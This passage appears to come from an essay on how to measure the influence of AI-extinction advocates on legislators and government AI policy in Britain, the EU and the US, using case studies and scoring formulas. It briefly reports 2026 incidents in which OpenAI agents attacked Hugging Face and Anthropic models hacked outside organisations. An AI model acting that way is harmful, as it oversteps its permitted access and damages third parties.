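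Newer programs compare the meaning of texts. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) matched members' speeches with lobby groups' position papers, looking for passages that were similar in meaning or where one implied the other. They had no list of true links to test against, so they used retweets and published records of meetings as a stand-in. Their best method had an AUC of 0.77, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair 77 percent of the time.

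That is much better than guessing, but too weak to justify accusing anyone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs of politicians and lobby groups have a real link. At a typical setting, a method of this quality would catch about 70 percent of the real links and wrongly flag about 30 percent of the other pairs, giving 14 correct matches and 294 false ones. Researchers can use the results to decide where to look and to find patterns across whole parties, but somebody still has to read the speeches.

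A copied mistake is better evidence of a statement's source than any of these scores. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for protecting Germans but says that "Canada should negotiate" an international agreement, evidently because ControlAI adapted the text from its Canadian campaign. If a member of the Bundestag repeated that mistake, readers could identify the source without software.

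### One sentence in two speeches

The Center for AI Safety's statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September 2023, crediting "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it on 26 October in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), crediting "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". Neither told listeners that the Center, a nonprofit with a policy agenda, had published it.

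The official transcripts therefore prove where the words came from, but they are weaker evidence that the statement changed either speaker's policy. Von der Leyen went straight from the quotation to her existing plans. She asked the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly and reminded members that in 2019, four years before the statement, she had promised an approach to AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. She also offered start-ups time on European supercomputers, which would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

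Sunak qualified the sentence. He placed a loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases", said people need not lose sleep over it, and noted that some experts think it will never happen. He announced a government institute to test AI models, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". His second reason for taking the danger seriously was that many of the biggest developers warned of it themselves. The heads of three of those developers had signed the statement, so the advocates' influence on him cannot be separated from that of the companies.

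Both leaders also proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Sunak spoke six weeks after von der Leyen and might have taken the idea from her, but the climate panel is such an obvious model that they could easily have thought of it separately.

A critic on an Italian mailing list, in *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, called von der Leyen's use of the industry's extinction warning a textbook case of regulatory capture. Quoting the warning is not enough to show capture, which means that an industry has steered regulation towards its own interest. Von der Leyen used the warning to argue for a law that regulates the industry.

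Pollsters have reused the sentence too. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70 percent agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When students at Harvard polled 273 undergraduates the next year, about 40 percent agreed. A politician who cites the 70 percent is reporting voters' opinion of a sentence that advocates wrote. The voters may be sincere, but their agreement is not an independent source for the claim.

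### ControlAI in the British parliament

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is a better test of persuasion, because its staff met politicians individually and then asked them to sign something. Leticia García Martínez, who runs the campaign, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42 percent were for members of the House of Commons, 35 percent for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

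By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatures, 93 of them from Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, co-written by lgonza. The Westminster signatures were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7 percent of the House of Commons had signed. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then and reported that 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after one. Even if all 160 were first meetings with new people, that makes about 78 signatures:

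$$160 \times 0.485 \approx 78$$

The other 47 or so must have signed without a meeting or before one began. ControlAI attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing their colleagues. Another politician may therefore have been the direct source for many signatories.

The statement asks for less than the campaign's publicity suggests. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The rest says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, and García Martínez says her later conversations with parliamentarians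 turned to a ban, but signing this statement does not mean endorsing one.

An outsider can check part of the record. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain names supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and anyone can ask them whether they signed. Parliament publishes its debates and amendments, including one that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and ControlAI says it helped draft the text.

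The number of briefings and the success rate are harder to check, because British MPs do not have to publish their meetings. The favourable comparison with eight other campaigns comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this connection and say that ControlAI commented on a draft. They also measure the campaign from December 2024, although García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024.

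Ministers, unlike ordinary MPs, must publish their meetings. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI groups between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. The difference reflects both the industry's much better access to ministers and ControlAI's choice to focus on ordinary MPs, whose meetings leave no public record.

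García Martínez says many parliamentarians were unfamiliar with the subject before the campaign, and that staffers and MPs had warned her nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". If she is right, ControlAI changed what the signatories were willing to say, a claim the Center for AI Safety cannot make about von der Leyen. Searching each signatory's speeches from before September 2024 could test this. García Martínez also credits two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

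Politicians also add causes of their own. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence despite acknowledging the danger. This is almost exactly ControlAI's argument. But she also complained that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and she wants heavy investment in British ones, which a campaign to prevent superintelligence would not obviously ask for.

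### Counting what legislators say

It is easy to find a few politicians who talk about extinction, so examples alone don't show how far the idea has spread. A researcher also has to count the politicians who don't talk about it. Advocates' collections of quotations can't provide that count, because they leave out everyone who said nothing or disagreed.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, is the closest thing to a census of what members of the US Congress say about AI. It used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work), concern about existential risk, and focus on competition with China. The project cost about $300.

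Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 of Congress's 535 members. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list names 21, ten of them Republicans, and its author describes 14 as at least somewhat concerned about safety. The other seven, including Senator Pete Ricketts, whom Public First backed for re-election, worry mostly about losing a race with China. Counting every member who talks about AGI would therefore have overstated the safety advocates' influence by half.

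The author checked some of the quotations and scores and found them reasonable, but calls the scores noisy. One reader added that members of Congress can express concern about something and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) shows how researchers might count politicians' statements more reliably. It covers 1,514,950 speeches in 33 parliaments, of which 19,411, or about 1.3 percent, possibly concerned AI. Of those, 5,317 were about AI and work. Because the study starts from all speeches, its figures can show whether a subject is getting a larger share of attention or politicians are talking more about everything. It measures hopes and fears about jobs, not extinction, but researchers could use the same method to count warnings about loss of control.

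Reading by hand catches ideas that a program would miss. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a researcher went through 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, looking for places where industry's way of describing AI had become the accepted one. But one reader decides what counts as industry's description, and a reader looking for x-risk advocates' influence could probably find that in the same transcripts.

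### A Democrat and a Republican

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, mentioned extinction in his November 2026 victory speech. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that he accused technology magnates of preparing bunkers for themselves, and quoted a warning that the AI "they're creating risks human extinction". Their wording leaves unclear whether Ossoff was giving the warning himself or accusing the magnates of preparing to escape a disaster they had predicted.

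AI executives are an obvious source for politicians' statements about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk has said much the same. The phrase "risks human extinction" is too short and ordinary to trace to any one advocate.

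Advocates work hard to put AI executives' words in front of politicians. A volunteers' handout called *AI Safety Briefing* quotes Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. A companion *Cheat Sheet* lists "key stats to drop" in meetings with legislators, including Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A senator who repeats that figure may have heard it from Amodei or from a volunteer using the sheet. The sheet itself is easier to trace, since its advice to "Adapt, but don't overcorrect" comes word for word from a post by García Martínez that the sheet recommends.

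Ossoff is not on the January list of members who take AGI seriously. Either the survey missed him or he started talking this way later in the year, after several alarming events. House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote a letter, published by his office, that cited three cases of Anthropic models hacking outsiders. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked both parties' new proposals to such incidents.

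Ossoff was speaking to voters who were already angry with technology companies, though not mainly about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and harm to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans favoured banning superintelligence when pollsters asked about it directly, Common Dreams reported. Ossoff's line probably came more from the executives and from voters' anger than from any particular advocate.

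Sanders has a clearer link to the advocates, since he appeared in a viral video with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. But when he said in a statement from his office that the future should not be in the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", he was fitting superintelligence into an argument against billionaires that he has made for decades.

The Republican example is Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, who identified his source more clearly than most politicians do. One witness at a House hearing in 2025 was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Johnson recalled Beall's remark about people growing numb to headlines about AI, and said he suspected that the day's testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified at the same hearing, so Beall may not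 have been the only source of the alarm. But the blogger Zvi, who shares the advocates' fears, complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark kept pulling back and stressing lesser dangers. If that is right, most of the alarm came from Beall.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, also credited Beall, telling him that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. The campaign page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* quotes her remark but omits the opening words that credit him. A reader who saw only that version would think she had reached this conclusion herself, when she was repeating an advocate's testimony back to him.

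Other members of Congress have come to fear AI for their own reasons. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House discussion in which John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that AI systems might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from using lethal force. A text-matching program might well link this to an x-risk paper because both involve losing control of AI, but McGuire was worried that AI would have too many moral scruples. Senator Josh Hawley has declared that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", an objection that has roots in conservative thought and owes little to effective altruism.

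### Messengers whose backing is hard to see

Arguments are harder to trace when they reach politicians through people who do not look like advocates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety media. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators, required 60 percent of participants' output to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

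ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says that the public knows too little about the danger and gets much of its information from creators. Hank Green, the SciShow star who made the sponsored episode, says he wants to show his viewers a range of opinions. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The sponsorship got the subject covered on his channel, but it clearly did not secure his agreement.

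Some viewers then write to their representatives. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from about 30,000 people, or roughly five each. A senator who says constituents are writing to her about superintelligence may be telling the truth, but a good share of the letters could have come through one organisation's website. The senders are still real people, and most of them presumably mean what they send.

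The industry's side is harder to trace because Leading the Future has undisclosed donors and two of its super PACs allegedly spent their money through Delaware companies. If such a company hired an influencer, viewers would depend on the influencer to tell them who had paid. The name of Green's sponsor, by contrast, is public.

The origins of Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation among Trump supporters, are disputed. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that it grew out of a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 the group held a meeting in New York for people from both left and right. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists,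 including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, called the group a regulatory programme presented as conservative. Kremer rejects that. She says Humans First was already separate from the Center when she joined, that it has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that he had not given to the Center for several years. She says her own reasons are stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes.

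Both accounts could be true, since x-risk advocates may have started the project and Kremer may sincerely believe in it. The letter's main demand resembles the licensing that x-risk advocates have sought since 2023, and requiring approval for only the most powerful models would be an odd way to stop chatbots from manipulating children. That suggests the project's founders had some influence on its policy, though Bannon and the other signatories had their own reasons to distrust technology companies. The Center's 2026 tax return must list its larger grants to other organisations, so it could show whether the Center kept funding the project after the two separated.

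## Estimating the effect on government AI agendas

X-risk advocates have met ministers, helped draft amendments and paid for fellows in senators' offices, and governments have since adopted some of what they wanted. The advocates may have had a great deal of influence on those decisions or none. Measuring their influence would require comparing what governments such as Britain's and California's did with what they would have done without the advocates, which nobody can observe.

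Political scientists have faced this problem for decades with farm lobbies, unions and trade associations. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives three reasons why influence is hard to measure. First, groups can exert it in several ways. They can lobby officials, campaign to change public opinion or help choose who holds office, and businesses also have influence because governments want their investment. Second, groups work against one another, so one that seems to have achieved nothing may have prevented something worse. Third, groups can influence policy at any stage, from the choice of topics to the enforcement of the final law.

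Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns did not change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns. A large budget, whether from Open Philanthropy or Andreessen Horowitz, is therefore weak evidence that the donor got the policy it wanted.

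### Following events and asking participants

The most common method is process tracing. A researcher reconstructs the steps between a group's demand and a government's decision, checking what the group wanted, whom it reached, how officials responded and what ended up in the policy text. A careful researcher can learn enough about a single case to test most rival explanations.

Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence because much lobbying happens in private, and a researcher who finds no record of a meeting may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. In one of Dür's examples, a group of oil companies prevented a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to an international body. The case study still rated the group as not very influential because it had affected only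 technical questions.

An easier method is to ask the people involved who had influence. Their answers cover every route of influence, but they measure only reputation. Lobbyists may exaggerate their success to please members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. Opponents may inflate it to provoke a backlash. Dür found that in European trade policy, campaigning nonprofits complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the nonprofits. People on both sides of the AI dispute have the same incentives. ControlAI gains if supporters believe its briefings work, and David Sacks gains if voters believe that effective altruists run AI policy.

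One remedy is to check people's claims about influence against documents. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 participants in Swiss energy policy about their own and others' influence, and compared the answers with what the groups had asked for in government consultations.

### Scoring how close the outcome came

The third method, preference attainment, leaves out the process and compares the outcome with what each group wanted. In its simplest form, a researcher places both on a scale and calculates:

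$$A = 1 - \frac{|x - O|}{R}$$

Here *x* is the group's preferred policy, *O* is the outcome and *R* is the length of the scale. A group that got exactly what it wanted scores 1, and a group at the opposite end of the scale from the outcome scores 0.

*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) gives the example of a European rule on tyre noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, manufacturers wanted no change (0), environmental groups wanted a strict limit (100), and an official who had worked on the rule placed the outcome at 75. The environmental groups therefore score 0.75 and the manufacturers 0.25.

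This formula ignores the starting point, which can reverse the result. In a second example, one group wants 20, another wants 50, and the outcome is 35. Both are 15 points away, so both score 0.85. But suppose the policy would have stayed at 20 if nobody had passed a law. The first group already had exactly what it wanted and lost 15 points, while the second gained 15. To capture this, Dür and colleagues subtract the group's distance from the outcome from its distance from the starting point, *S*:

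$$G = |x - S| - |x - O|$$

The first group scores −15 and the second +15.

The choice changed the result for 112 disputed issues in EU legislation. Business was typically closer to the outcome than citizen groups were, so the simple formula would have counted business as the winner. But the typical starting point was little or no European regulation, and the final law usually moved away from it. Measured from that starting point, citizen groups gained 25 points on average and business lost about 2.

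The corrected measure has its own bias. When no rules exist, a group that wants the strictest possible rules cannot score below zero, because any new rule brings policy closer to its goal. X-risk advocates are often in that position, so a positive score is weak evidence that they influenced policy.

Neither formula can separate influence from luck. Suppose officials chose a policy at random, with every point from 0 to 100 equally likely. A group that wanted 50 would be 25 points away on average and would average a score of 0.75 without doing anything, while a group that wanted 0 or 100 would average 0.5. Moderate groups therefore tend to look more influential than radical ones. Dür mentions a related method that scored the United States only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries for influence over the 1992 climate convention, probably because the US position was extreme.

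*Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) concludes that researchers cannot measure influence directly. They have to infer it from a group's success, its actions and a plausible account of what would have happened otherwise. Dür recommends using both process tracing and preference attainment, because the first tends to underestimate influence and the second tends to overestimate it.

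### Influence over what gets discussed

Both methods usually start once there is a proposal, but a group may have had its largest effect before then. Political scientists call this early influence agenda-setting, or the "second face of power", a phrase that goes back to a 1962 article by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. Dür gives the example of a European law that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups shaped the text before it was published and have nothing left to ask for. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups were powerless.

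Agenda-setting also includes keeping a subject away from lawmakers, which leaves even less evidence. Deborah Raji alleges this when she complains that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of the harms of existing AI. A useful way to measure influence is to compare what a government planned to discuss before the advocates' campaign with what it discussed afterwards, and Britain offers an unusually clear example.

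### Britain in 2023

In March 2023 the British government did not intend to regulate advanced AI. Its white paper said it "would be premature" to make specific rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Ministers also announced £100 million for a taskforce meant mainly to give Britain its own AI capabilities, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international safety summit, turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. In November the summit met at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

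This happened so quickly that a researcher can rule out some causes. The prime minister, the governing party and the weak economy were the same in June as in March. ChatGPT alone does not explain the change either, since it already had 100 million monthly users before the white paper came out, though politicians may have needed time to react.

The number of prominent people issuing warnings did increase. In late March the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and Hogarth signed it. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, resigned from Google to speak about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. When Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering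 at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

The Downing Street meeting is the most important step in this sequence, and accounts of it conflict. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the company heads discussed with Sunak how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself and invited them to a summit he was already planning. If TIME is right, somebody had persuaded Sunak before the meeting.

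Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the three company heads why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This is difficult to reconcile with TIME's own chronology, which places the meeting about a week before the Center for AI Safety published that declaration. The company heads might have signed it by then, and Sunak might have seen it early. The sources may also have merged two memories, a common problem with interviews held long after the event.

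Sunak's ambition is the main rival explanation. He said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* presented the summit as an attempt at global leadership in a field important to Britain. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a summit in 2018. Ambition explains well why Sunak wanted to host a summit, but it doesn't explain why the summit was about catastrophic risk, since he could have invited the same leaders to discuss jobs or scientific research.

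The people who ran the project are also part of how these concerns reached policy. Clifford, a technology investor, says he led the taskforce's design and then the summit negotiations. Hogarth, an entrepreneur, had publicly warned about a race to build AGI, and he called AI safety "under-resourced" in the UK government's announcement of his appointment. The government evidently wanted someone with these views, but the appointment doesn't show who had persuaded it to choose such a person.

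Campaigners got much less from the summit than they asked for. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals to prevent extinction from AI, recommended that Britain:

- announce another summit, three months later, to found an international body for AI safety by treaty;
- support a global cap on the computing power used to train a model;
- require companies to prove that critical experiments were safe before running them.

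The governments at Bletchley agreed to hold more summits and to work with companies on testing models. They did not agree to a treaty, a cap or compulsory proof of safety, the three measures the campaigners wanted. If voluntary testing counts as half a point and the rest as zero, the campaigners scored 0.5 out of 3, or 0.17. Advocates who had wanted only a summit and a government testing body would have scored the full 1.

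The companies kept control of the terms of access. According to TIME, British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request, decided they could run the tests they wanted without the weights, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Britain also passed no law on advanced AI, and Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man".

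The institute outlasted Sunak's government, which makes it harder to see as one politician's project, but Labour changed its emphasis. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024) described a turn from safety towards adopting AI at home. According to Fortune (2025), the government said in February 2025 that the renamed AI Security Institute would not work on bias or free speech.

There is moderately strong evidence that warnings of extinction changed the subject of the taskforce and the summit, but only weak evidence that effective altruist organisations were responsible rather than the company heads or well-known scientists such as Hinton. These groups overlapped, and all of them gave Sunak much the same message in the same few weeks.

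### The American executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order covered discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and much else. The part closest to existential-risk advocates' concerns required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and to share the results of safety tests.

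Of the three cases, this one has the most direct evidence that people funded by x-risk donors took part. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had played a key role in drafting the order, and RAND confirmed that its staff, including Jeff Alstott, had been involved. RAND had accepted grants from Open Philanthropy for AI work earlier that year. Few attempts to trace influence can show that the experts took part in drafting.

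But RAND's participation does not prove that it influenced the order. White House officials may have already decided to require reports from developers and wanted RAND's help with the details. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House that July to test their models before release, so the administration was already working on the subject. To show that RAND changed the order, a researcher would need earlier drafts, or an official willing to say which provisions came from RAND and which would have been included anyway.

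The threshold is weak evidence of who wrote the order, because many people were proposing something similar. As *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts, researchers argued in 2023 that governments could limit their rules to a few risky models by regulating only those trained with the most computing power. The EU later adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's.

Biden's threshold was also high enough to exempt every existing model. Computing power for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the time needed to get from 10^25 operations to 10^26 was:

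$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 4} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

Safety advocates could welcome such a rule because it would cover the next generation of models, and companies could accept it because it placed no immediate burden on them. Both groups would score well on preference attainment for that provision. But Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had argued for more on licensing than they got, since the order required companies to report on their models but not to get permission to build or release them.

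President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so an attainment score for the reporting rule would fall from close to 1 in 2023 to 0 in 2025. But California's legislators used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in both of their bills on advanced AI.

There is strong evidence that RAND helped to write the order, but only weak evidence that RAND substantially changed what it said. The revocation also shows how easily a new president could undo whatever RAND had achieved.

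### California's two bills

In California, outside groups that sponsor a bill often propose it and help write it. Senate Bill 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI; and Economic Security Action California, an economic policy group. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of arguments for existential risk, describes the bill as "aimed largely at addressing hypothesized existential risks".

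Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same author, Scott Wiener. The table lists seven provisions that the sponsors of SB 1047 sought at some point in 2024. Each side gets one point for every provision on which it finally got the outcome it wanted, on the assumption that opponents wanted none of the seven in state law.

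| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Sponsors | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Passed, then vetoed | Enacted | 1 | 0 |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Passed, then vetoed | Enacted | 1 | 0 |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Passed, then vetoed | Enacted | 1 | 0 |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | Passed, then vetoed | Absent | 0 | 1 |
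| Hire an independent auditor every year | Passed, then vetoed | Absent | 0 | 1 |
| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Passed, then vetoed | Absent | 0 | 1 |
| Create a state division for advanced models | Dropped before the final vote | Absent | 0 | 1 |
| **Attainment** | **Sponsors 0, opponents 1** | | **3/7 = 0.43** | **4/7 = 0.57** |

The opponents score higher on the simple formula, but California had none of these rules at the start, so the sponsors gained 0.43 and the opponents lost the same amount. The scores also depend on which provisions are counted and how they are weighted. Leaving out the state division, which Wiener had given up before the final vote, produces a tie at 0.5. If the duty of care counts three times as much as any other provision, because it would have made companies easier to sue, the sponsors' score falls to 0.33.

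Opposition was also only partial. Several companies said they would prefer federal rules, and large developers had already published safety plans voluntarily. Companies' positions can change too. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, notes that in 15 months OpenAI's Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. A researcher who relied on his testimony would have given OpenAI a very different score from one who relied on its lobbying.

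Anthropic would score close to 1 on SB 53 because it endorsed the bill in September 2025. The text was nearly final by then, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what the company originally wanted or what it changed in the bill.

Industry lobbying is an obvious explanation for Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill. Newsom argued that it covered only large, expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He may have believed this, or he may have wanted a respectable reason to avoid a fight with the state's richest industry. He later signed a law that also applies only to the largest models.

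SB 53 also has a rival explanation. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener revised SB 53 to reflect it. The advisers' work probably made those provisions easier for Newsom to accept. But he appointed the group in response to SB 1047, so that bill's sponsors had set the group's agenda.

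California offers the strongest causal evidence of the three cases. An x-risk organisation helped to put a specific bill before the legislature, the legislature passed it, and its less demanding provisions became law a year later. Without the sponsors, California might eventually have passed some law on advanced AI, but probably not this one in 2025. The four provisions missing from the law show the influence of the sponsors' opponents.

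### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. X-risk advocates opposed this moratorium, which would have blocked SB 53. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The advocates would get a perfect score on any measure of attainment, but so would everyone else who opposed the moratorium. That includes 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who objected to losing their powers. *The Flood*, Leicht's 2026 essay on AI politics, calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad" and lists child-safety groups, labour unions and populists among its members.

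The large majority makes it harder to credit any one group. The amendment needed 51 votes and got 99, so x-risk advocates decided the result on the day only if at least 49 of those supporters would otherwise have voted against it.

The dispute was also less one-sided than the final count. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' rights. She then abandoned the deal, and once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn's decision therefore mattered more than most of the 99 votes. The reasons she gave publicly were about children, creators such as musicians, and conservatives, and had little to do with extinction.

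There is good evidence that x-risk advocates took part in the campaign, but very little that the moratorium would have survived without them. The case that the child-safety groups and the states made the difference is stronger, because their concerns match those of the senator whose change of mind broke the compromise.

### Incidents, company heads and public fear in 2026

Events in summer 2026 gave governments reasons to act that did not depend on any lobby. They included an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had breached outside organisations. In September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the companies promised to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their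 tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The promise about hacking almost certainly came from the incidents, since it describes what had just happened. Advocates had proposed auditors before then, including in SB 1047. The incidents may have persuaded the White House to act, and it then picked from ideas that advocates and others had already prepared. If so, the advocates influenced the content of the agreement more than the decision to make one. But outside audits are ordinary practice in finance, so officials could have thought of them without an x-risk group.

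The heads of AI companies also influence government agendas, and their effect is hard to separate from the advocates' because some of them share the advocates' fears. Forlini reported that Altman and Dario Amodei issued loud public warnings in September, but Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. The administration feared that a slowdown would mean losing ground to China and would sink the stock market, which AI companies had lifted.

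The stock market gives the AI industry influence that doesn't appear in lobbying reports, so comparing the two sides' lobbying budgets leaves it out. If a president protects AI companies because voters' savings depend on them, the companies benefit whether or not they asked for protection. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) studies this kind of success, in which groups achieve their goals without active lobbying.

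The companies' public statements can also be a poor guide to their leaders' aims. Reuters reported that while OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules, Leading the Future was working to elect members of Congress who opposed restrictions. OpenAI said that its president, Greg Brockman, had donated to the group in a personal capacity, and the group said it wanted a strong national framework. A researcher scoring the industry's position on federal regulation would have to decide which of these positions to count.

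Public opinion may also cause governments to act. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation, reports that in exit polls in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, between 55 and 58 percent of voters thought AI would hurt society. More than half of voters in each state called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

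Other polls suggest that these fears put limited pressure on politicians. Cato cites an October survey in which less than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th of 11 issues. Voters may well call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly, but then base their vote on the cost of living.

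Fear of AI does not explain the changes in policy on its own, because it was already widespread when Biden issued his order, and Trump revoked the order anyway. In the July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of voters agreed with the extinction statement. The polls asked different questions, so they do not show whether fear has since risen or fallen.

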